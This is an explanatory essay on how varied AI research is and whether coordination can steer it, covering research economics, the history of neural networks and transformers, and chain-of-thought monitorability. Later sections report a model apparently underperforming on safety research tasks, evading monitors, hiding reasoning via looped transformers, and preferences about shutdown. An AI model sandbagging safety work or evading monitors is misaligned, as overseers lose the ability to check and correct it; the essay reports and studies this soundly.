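Using more methods helps in both columns. The comparison between few projects and many is less clear, because ten projects with two methods now beat three projects with three (62% to 49%). A merger that closed seven projects would do the most damage if the hard part were carrying out a known idea, and the least if it were finding the right idea.

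### Why competitors crowd together

Competing firms won't necessarily choose the variety of research approaches that gives the best chance of a discovery. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) attributed this partly to the winner of a research race taking most of the reward. Each firm wants to be the one that solves the problem, although society benefits whichever firm does.

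In a hypothetical example, two firms compete for a prize of 100, which they split if both succeed. Method A has a 50% chance of working, and method B has an independent 30% chance. If both firms use A, they succeed or fail together, so each can expect 25. If one switches to B, the chance that at least one firm succeeds rises from 50% to 65%. But the firm that switches can expect only 22.5, because it has a 15% chance of winning the whole prize and a 15% chance of splitting it. Both firms therefore stay with A.

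Dasgupta and Maskin assume in their model that the two firms are alike, unusual methods cost more, and a second success adds nothing. The last assumption fits AI badly, since customers gain from having two good AI models to choose from. Scherer notes that the case for parallel work is stronger when successes differ in useful ways.

Firms can also crowd into the same problem. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) assume a fixed number of researchers who can choose freely among problems and receive the full value of what they discover. Suppose one problem is worth 100 and another 50, and a researcher working alone has a 40% chance of solving either. Two researchers working on the same problem have a 50% chance of solving it between them. If they split up, the expected value of their work is 60. If both choose the more valuable problem, the total is only 50, but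 neither will switch because each expects 25 by staying and 20 by moving to the other problem.

The crowding gets worse over time because researchers also ignore the future. A valuable problem left unsolved this year can still be solved next year, so there is less reason to rush than each competitor thinks. Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly estimate that, before counting this effect, the best allocation of researchers would produce up to about 20% more value than the competitive one. Patents don't help because they reward solutions, while the crowding happens because nobody owns the unsolved problems.

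Having more firms in a race doesn't necessarily lead them to the most valuable research. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, and towards difficult ones when they can keep more of the value. In *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) add that more competitors strengthen the preference for easy projects. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6, but whichever is invented second loses half its value, so the total is 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does. When many firms compete, each has little chance of making the second discovery, so it cares mostly about making the first and pursues the drug, which is quicker to invent.

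Bryan and colleagues then estimated the size of this effect from drug companies' choices in the first half of 2020. They calculated that 74% more firms would have worked on Covid-19 vaccines if someone had directed them for the public good. Most of the gap arose because companies can't collect the full value of a vaccine, but a small part remained even when the researchers assumed that companies could. This is modest evidence that racing contributed to the gap, and it comes from an industry with much slower product cycles than AI.

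Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) describes another mechanism. Companies work on what sells now because, if they improved a technology nobody needs yet, someone else would probably improve on it again before they could sell anything. Researchers with unusual interests partly correct this by working on unpopular ideas anyway. Acemoglu's 2023 lecture *Distorted Innovation* extends the argument to differences in profit margins and to harms that fall on other people.

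### Whether someone else would have found it

Many discoveries have more than one discoverer. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and other scientists repeated many of Henry Cavendish's unpublished discoveries without knowing about them. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 similar cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, took such cases to suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his strongest statement of this view, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

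If Merton is right, stopping one team often only delays a result. In the earlier patent-race example, cutting the number of firms from four to three adds ten months to the expected wait, but cutting it from two to one adds five years. If only one team is interested, stopping it ends the search until somebody else takes up the idea.

A list of duplicated discoveries can't show how common duplication is. *How common is independent discovery?*, by Clancy, reviews attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone else had already published their current project, which implies that about 2.5% of projects are published by someone else before they are finished. A study of structural biology between 1999 and 2017 found that separate teams had worked on 2.9% of proteins at the same time. If others have a 2% to 3% chance each year of publishing an idea that a researcher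 has abandoned, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years.

Clancy warns that this treats all ideas alike. Duplication is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be important, and scientists compete hardest over those. Dasgupta and Maskin cite the biologist Peter Medawar's view that if James Watson and Francis Crick hadn't found the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling almost certainly would have found it very soon. That structure was a famous problem, whereas a minor result about proteins could go undiscovered for decades.

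When scientists lose contact with each other, their research can diverge. During the First World War, citations of scientists on the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. American and Soviet mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Separating American and Chinese AI research could therefore increase the variety of methods, but each side would lose access to the other's results.

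### Discoveries that nobody was aiming at

AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman doubt that anyone can plan the route to an important discovery. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the necessary steps often look nothing like the goal. Vacuum tubes led to computers, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build computers.

They had tested a small version of this idea with simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends. When the program bred the robots that finished closest to the exit, it solved the maze in three of 40 runs. When it ignored the exit and bred robots that ended up somewhere new, it succeeded in 39. However, they had designed the maze to trap robots that headed straight for the exit, and its walls limited the number of new places to go. Without an outer wall, breeding robots that ended up somewhere new rarely solved the maze either.

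Economists noticed the same unpredictability. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, thought it largely explained why big industrial laboratories hadn't completely replaced private inventors.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that ideas succeed partly because they suit the computers and software that happen to exist, so a good idea can fail if it doesn't suit them. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly. Graphics chips, which companies developed for video games, do it quickly. As manufacturers tailor chips more closely to today's methods, ideas that need a different kind of chip become harder to test.

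Merton's view and Stanley and Lehman's can both be right at different stages. When the groundwork for a discovery has been done and its value is obvious, many teams will be close behind the first. Before then, the necessary work may depend on a few people whom most of their colleagues consider misguided. The history of AI contains examples of both.

### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks became popular in the late 1980s and then fell out of favour. By the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other techniques, and computer-vision teams hand-designed the features their programs looked for. A few groups kept working on neural networks, notably Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, Yann LeCun's in New York and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Switzerland. From 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, funded a small programme that kept several of these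 groups in contact.

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Their network, trained on two graphics cards made for gamers, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Few vision researchers expected this, although speech researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM were already getting good results with neural networks. Most of the leading entries in the following year's contest used the same approach.

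The breakthrough would probably have come without Krizhevsky's team, perhaps a year or two later. In 2011 Schmidhuber's group used similar networks and graphics chips to beat people at recognising traffic signs. Stopping all four groups in 2000 would have been more serious, because so few others were working on neural networks. That loss is still hard to estimate, because large collections of labelled photographs and easily programmable graphics chips arrived only in the late 2000s and might have led newcomers to neural networks anyway.

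Hooker's argument fits this case well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later researchers at Stanford trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

### The transformer

Nearly all leading language models are based on the transformer, a design that eight researchers at Google published in June 2017. They were trying to improve machine translation. The best systems at the time processed a sentence one word at a time, which was slow on chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer processes all the words together and uses a mechanism called attention to determine which ones are relevant to each other.

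Other researchers were close to the same discovery. Researchers in Montreal had introduced attention for translation in 2014. In May 2017, a month before Google's paper, Facebook published a translation system that also avoided processing text one word at a time, though it used a different kind of network.

The Google team expected its design to work on images and sound as well as text. Fewer people foresaw the results of training a transformer only to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later, in June 2018, and Google followed that October with BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in missing words.

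The transformer is a poor test of independent discovery, because Google published the design and the code, so nobody had to find it again. Without Google, someone else would probably have produced a fast alternative to word-by-word processing within a year or two, since demand was strong and Facebook nearly had one. It is much less certain that this alternative would have scaled up as well as the transformer did. An agreement restricting research towards AGI in 2017 might also have failed to cover the transformer, because at the time it looked like just a better translator.

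### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had expected something like it. Other groups had already trained models on successful solutions the models had generated themselves, and DeepSeek had published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in February 2024.

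Competitors took only a few months to match OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, Alibaba followed that month, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and an explanation of how it had trained the model. Moonshot announced a similar model the same day. In an experimental version of R1, reinforcement learning alone raised the score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, compared with the 74% OpenAI had reported for o1.

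This resembles one of Merton's multiples, except that DeepSeek and the others knew that OpenAI had succeeded. That knowledge is valuable even without the method. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimates that perhaps 25 organisations could have made one at the end of 1947 merely from knowing that it was possible. DeepSeek may also have had more direct help. OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation from its models. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though text from the web may have included some.

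Coordination has the most influence over a line of research when the fewest people think that research matters, which is also when governments and companies are least likely to try to coordinate. In 2000, a single funding body could have made a real difference to neural network research, but by 2024 researchers in several countries knew what to try. If OpenAI alone had agreed not to train reasoning models, Google or DeepSeek would probably have released one within a year. An agreement would have needed to cover at least those three companies to delay the method for much longer.

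### How varied AI research is

A field can contain many research methods and still have little variety if most of the work uses one of them. One common index of variety accounts for this by dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of each method's share of the work. Ten methods with equal shares score 10. If one method has 80% of the work and the other nine divide the rest equally, the score is about 1.6.

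Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos applied several such measures to AI papers in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020). They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in the preceding years, even as the number of papers rose quickly. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than university research, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The study predates ChatGPT, so it now mainly documents how the concentration began.

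In 2021 Bernard Koch and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers were testing their methods on a shrinking set of datasets, most of which came from a few elite institutions. In 2024 Koch and David Peterson argued that reliance on shared benchmarks had turned AI research into a monoculture, because people are less likely to work on improving a method that scores badly at first. But benchmarks also make it easy to notice when an outsider is right, as vision researchers did in 2012.

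Leading companies now keep much of their research secret, so published papers don't show everything they are trying. They may be testing more ideas than the similarity of their products suggests. Some new laboratories are pursuing other methods, such as LeCun's world models, but with a small fraction of the leading companies' money.

### Research by AI systems

If AI makes experiments cheaper, laboratories should try more methods. In Nelson's example, three prototypes are best when each costs $10 million and a month of delay costs $1 million. At $2 million per prototype, the best number is six. But extra attempts help only if they differ from each other, and AI systems may keep suggesting the same ones.

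The broadest evidence from 2026 is a study of 41.3 million papers by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January. They found that scientists who used AI as a tool published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. However, the range of topics was about 5% narrower in research that used AI. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards problems that already have plenty of data. Scientists who adopt AI may also differ from those who don't in ways that affect these results. The study covered the natural sciences, so it is only indirect evidence about AI research, and it provides little evidence about AI systems that choose experiments themselves.

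Language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics and found that only about 200 per topic were distinct. Still, expert reviewers rated the model's best ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. When other researchers carried out the ideas in a follow-up study, ratings fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. Current models are far stronger, so these results may not apply to them.

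Using models from several companies might not solve the problem. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues compared dozens of language models and found that models from different developers often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. If similar advice led five laboratories to switch from five different methods to the same one, their combined chance of success in the earlier example would fall from 67% to 20%. A single laboratory whose AI system tested all five methods would have a 67% chance.

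Developers can design a research system to preserve variety. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps a varied collection of them, including some that aren't the current best, in case they lead to better ones. The approach draws on the same line of research as Stanley and Lehman's maze experiment. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. A computer can check such an answer immediately, so the system could try thousands of strange programs. Alignment research rarely has such a clear test, so a system that keeps odd ideas there needs another way to identify the good ones.

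## Whether coordination can steer research

Governments and developers that can tell which research is dangerous can slow that research without slowing the rest. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) introduced the term differential technological development for delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and other funders. It follows the example of clean energy, where states have favoured low-emission technologies because these reduce the harm from others. A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it or replace it. In AI, examples might be a test that detects deception in a model, software that repairs security flaws before hackers find them, and a narrow medical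 model used in place of a general one.

### The order of arrival

Pacing steers research only if safety work continues at close to its usual speed while capabilities work slows down. Suppose that AI able to break into most computer networks will arrive in 2030, and AI able to secure them in 2032. If an agreement delays both by three years, the networks are still exposed for two years, from 2033 to 2035. If it delays only the attacking AI by three years, the defensive AI arrives first.

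Developing the defence one year earlier would halve the period of exposure from two years to one, but the threat would still come before the defence. If the risk of disaster is 5% per year, the total risk would fall from 9.8% to 5%. This helps if the danger builds up gradually, but not if the first attack does irreparable damage.

Nobody knows the dates in advance, so it is more realistic to work with chances. If the dangerous technology arrives at a rate of a per year and the protective one at a rate of b, independently of each other, the protective one comes first with probability

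b/(a + b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, that probability is one in three. Halving both rates doubles the expected wait for each technology but leaves the probability unchanged. Halving only a raises it to one in two, and doubling b as well raises it to two in three.

Researchers often can't build a defence until they have the dangerous system to study, so it is optimistic to assume that the two can be developed independently. When the defence depends on the system, steering can at most shorten the time between them.

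### Grants, prizes, chips and secrecy

Public and charitable funding is the simplest way to steer research. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had backed 60 projects in eight countries. The grants moved researchers into alignment, but nobody has shown that they led to any protective technique being developed sooner. The fund equals about 0.004% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. A small sum can still matter if hardly anyone else is funding the work, as CIFAR's support for neural networks did.

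Prizes suit problems where the sponsor would recognise a good answer but doesn't know who might have one. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways to make an AI model report what it knows, even when a false report would look better to people. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The prizes drew newcomers to the problem, which few people had been working on and which is still unsolved.

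Shared computing power changes who can do research. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It lets university researchers run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford. But the chips are equally good for capabilities research, so the machine affects what gets researched only through the rules about who may use it. The British government promised its AI safety researchers priority access.

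Publication norms work by withholding results. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. By August two master's students at Brown University had released a copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power, so the norm delayed the technology by about six months. The delay had some protective value, because when OpenAI released the full model that November, it also released a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, although the company thought this too inaccurate to rely on alone.

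### The effort to keep reasoning readable

Efforts to keep models' written reasoning readable involve both shared safety benchmarks and rules against particular methods. Before a reasoning model answers or acts, it writes intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. Developers can have a second model read this text and flag anything suspicious.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. The paper explains that a transformer can do only so many steps of reasoning in one pass through its network. To solve a hard problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so some of its reasoning must appear in the text. On easier problems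 a model may tend to write out its reasoning without needing to, which is a weaker basis for monitoring.

Several ordinary development decisions could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so with enough of it the written reasoning may drift away from normal English. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reasoning that hides its real motive. New architectures could let a model do long chains of reasoning internally, without writing them down.

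Korbak and colleagues did not ask for a ban on any of these. They asked developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if later training had made its reasoning harder to read.

The tests came fairly quickly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed inexpensive measures of legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities released CoT-Control, an open set of more than 14,000 tasks. A model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes.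 A low score is good because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it.

Rules against specific methods have been harder to apply, even for a company willing to follow them. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training, and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused him.

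### The reward for breaking the norm

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra as a "looped transformer". A looped transformer passes its data through the same block of the network several times before producing any text, so people cannot read the reasoning it does during those passes. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found such models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to distil.

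A developer gets these benefits itself, while everyone shares the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $10 billion a year running its models and can save half of that by looping. If it expects to lose $1 billion through worse monitoring, it gains $4 billion by switching, even if the added risk to other people far outweighs that gain. Its rivals then have to match its lower prices.

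OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper. He and his colleagues replied that they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

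A company can also make its models' reasoning less readable just by saving computing power. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that wrote out long reasoning sometimes matched a larger one that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power.

### What OpenAI reported about monitorability in 2026

In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could control its written reasoning in only 0.3% of long test cases. By September the results were much worse, with newer models showing more control. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The March tests used longer reasoning, which lowers scores, so they aren't directly comparable. In some simulated attacks,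 Astra wrote no reasoning at all.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to. Without such instructions, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in its reasoning. The decline therefore shows that monitoring has become less dependable, not that the model is more dangerous. The decline has continued. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found the next version even better at evading monitors in some tests.

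Readable text can also mislead its readers. In a British test, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the result, and two models from one family may miss the same things. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they would otherwise have missed.

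OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models harder to monitor. Some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, but so did lower perplexity, which comes from ordinary progress in training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. The March study found that reinforcement learning reduced this control, so its effect isn't settled. OpenAI calls the measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

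If that is right, a ban on looped transformers would only slow the decline. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would go further, because they would hold back any model that people could no longer monitor, whatever the reason.

Companies were already discussing joint limits on unmonitorable architectures in early October, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers, including one who was coordinating that work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that frontier companies shouldn't make models any harder to monitor while their safety depends on monitoring. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. In a reply quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it agreed with them that preserving monitorability requires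 an industry-wide commitment.

So far the effort has changed what OpenAI measures and discloses much more than what it builds. Disclosure also has some legal backing in Europe. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI has, must send regulators a report on each model's evaluations by the time the model reaches the market. None of this prevents a company from releasing a model whose scores have fallen.

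Readable reasoning may be only a temporary protection. Researchers are working on replacements, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, and keeping reasoning readable for longer gives them more time. If the protection is temporary, the order of events matters here too, because the extra time changes the outcome only if a replacement is ready before the reasoning becomes useless.

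### Judging hazards without predicting discoveries

Critics of steering research can point to the history of unplanned discoveries. If nobody can predict which research will matter, a committee that blocks dangerous lines of work will sometimes block the most useful ones.

Chain of thought is a good example. Researchers first asked models to reason step by step because it improved the answers. A 2021 rule against techniques that increase models' reasoning ability could have blocked it, leaving developers without the best way they now have to see what their models are doing.

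One reply is that a regulator often doesn't need to predict what a method will discover. A regulator can tell from how a looped transformer works that it hides some of the reasoning, whether it later helps cure a disease or only makes chatbots cheaper. The scientists at Asilomar likewise matched their precautions to the risk of each experiment without guessing which would succeed.

Inspecting research for hazards works best when the hazard is part of the method. It works badly for general methods, whose dangers depend on what people later do with them. For example, the transformer would probably have passed such an inspection in 2017.

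A hazardous method may still be worth allowing, because banning it would also give up its benefits. For example, grading a model's reasoning can teach it to conceal its motives, but Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that some forms of this grading could greatly improve alignment. They therefore warn against preserving readable reasoning unconditionally, and would accept a small loss of readability for a large gain in alignment. A requirement to show that a new method is safe enough would allow such exceptions, though a flat ban would be easier to enforce.

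### Safety research that raises capability

Research is hardest to steer when the same work both protects against a danger and adds to it. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two attempts looked better. They wanted a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success, which intensified the AI race.

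Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, has argued that its benefits outweighed this cost, partly because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. That may well be true, but it can't be checked.

In the earlier example, defence arrives two years after attack. If a line of safety research brings the defence forward by 12 months and the attack by four, the gap shrinks from 24 months to 16. If it instead brings the attack forward by 15 months, with the same effect on the defence, the gap grows to 27. Funders would need to estimate both effects, but researchers who want a grant have a reason to emphasise only the effect on defence.

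Companies will usually pay for safety research that also improves their products. Public and charitable money therefore makes more of a difference when it funds safety research with little commercial value, which is also less likely to speed up capabilities.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose along with models' general capabilities. A company can improve such a score just by building a stronger model, so the benchmark can hide a lack of safety research and gives the company no reason to do more. Tests of monitorability are better in this respect, since OpenAI's results got worse as its models improved.

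AI systems that do research could make steering harder still. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi discusses an OpenAI experiment with matched coding tasks. Astra met about 16% of the hidden requirements when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model finds the safety tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly.

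Under Amodei's waiting period, safety researchers could use each new model first. If that model does less on safety tasks than on equivalent capabilities tasks, for whatever reason, and neither the researchers nor their monitors notice, the researchers will have less of a head start than they think.

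## How much systems from different developers differ in values, and what happens when they meet

Unless one project shuts out all the others, AI systems from several developers will exist at the same time. They may compete for the same resources, negotiate with each other or work together against people's wishes. Which of these they do depends partly on how much their values differ.

### What it means for an AI system to have values

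"Values" can mean what a developer's written specification says about how its models should behave and what they should prioritize. It can also mean stable patterns in a model's choices, whether or not anyone intended them, or the aims that a deployer gives the model. Two companies negotiating a contract could use the same model, with the same specification and the same patterns, to pursue opposite results. None of these meanings requires a model to have feelings.

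Aligned systems can have different values, because a model is aligned if it does what its developers or users intend, and different developers or users may intend different things. OpenAI's specification of April 2025 included the principle that no topic is off limits, whereas Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Two models could therefore both be doing what their developers intended even if one discusses the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 freely and the other refuses to.

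Developers can adjust narrower preferences too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training an open model to accept preset levels of financial risk, after which its choices closely matched the targets. A cautious pension fund and a hedge fund could start with the same model and end up with two well-aligned models that invest very differently.

### Conflicts that specifications don't settle

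Even developers who want the same thing can get different results, because no specification covers every case. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps in specifications by forcing models to choose between two reasonable values. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and used AI to write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model can do exactly what the manager asks or protect the business from a bad decision.

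Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and an automated process scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Claude models tended to stress ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models stressed efficiency, and Gemini and Grok stressed emotional depth. For some other values, such as "business effectiveness", the developer made little difference, even though some models expressed that value 4.5 times as often as others.

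Five of the models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same specification, yet they disagreed as well. One answer about whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions emphasised fairness, and another emphasised the market. Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges check the answers against the specification. All five models passed in 76% of randomly chosen cases, but in only 18% of the cases where OpenAI's models disagreed most. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. If rival companies adopted a common specification, their models would probably still behave differently where its wording was open to interpretation.

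The study can't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Claude models wrote roughly two-thirds of the requests, which may have favoured topics on which Claude stands out. All 12 models now have successors.

### Models from different countries

Asking a model directly for its political opinions gives unreliable results, because small changes in wording can change the answer. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used a less direct method in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourably the writer seemed to view that person.

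American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. Some of this gap comes from the language, since the same model gave different ratings in different languages. But the developer's home region was also associated with differences in ratings, separately from language.

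Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and the environment, while Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model was closer to official positions than Alibaba's, perhaps because Alibaba wants foreign customers. Buyl and colleagues couldn't tell whether such differences came from the training text or from the developers' later decisions. Their list of people also contains too many Westerners, especially Americans.

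A developer's nationality can be a poor guide to its model's positions. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' votes on United Nations resolutions with those of the Security Council's five permanent members. On recent resolutions, the Chinese model DeepSeek was closer to France and Britain than to China. The American models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were far from the United States and closest to Russia or China, depending on the measure. The United States often opposes resolutions that most countries support, so a model that approves of most resolutions will often differ from it, even if the model doesn't favour Russian foreign policy.

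Other work also found real but uneven differences. In personality-style tests, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that Chinese models differed from the others on some traits but overlapped with them on many, a result it treats as exploratory. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) reports that models judged the same policy differently depending on which state had endorsed it. That could matter a lot if governments use AI to assess each other's treaty proposals.

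### Preferences inferred from repeated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's choices fit together into a single ranking. They listed 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them many times, with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best explained the choices. The probability of choosing x over y is

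Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If x scores 1 more than y and both variances are 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest ones had circular preferences (x over y, y over z, but z over x) less than 1% of the time. Larger models also had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train their models on much of the same text. If so, competing projects may be producing systems with increasingly similar values without agreeing to.

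Similar values aren't necessarily good ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which OpenAI presumably never intended. If several companies' models picked up the same bias from the same text, users who switched companies would still encounter it. Models that are very similar on average can also differ on important questions. For example, two models could agree about 490 of 500 outcomes but disagree about whether an AI should let its developer switch it off.

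Later studies support the finding about consistency but make it harder to interpret. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models were also more consistent when choosing between real tasks rather than descriptions of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven newer models, six of them Chinese, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. But the paper also reports a gap between what models say they prefer and how they behave. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the setting where it is deployed, so the same system might appear to have different values as a tutor than as a policy adviser.

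### Similar answers and shared errors

Models from rival companies can give very similar answers to ordinary requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or an advertisement, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between two different models was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o, an American one, scored 0.81, and their advertisements for an iPhone case shared several phrases.

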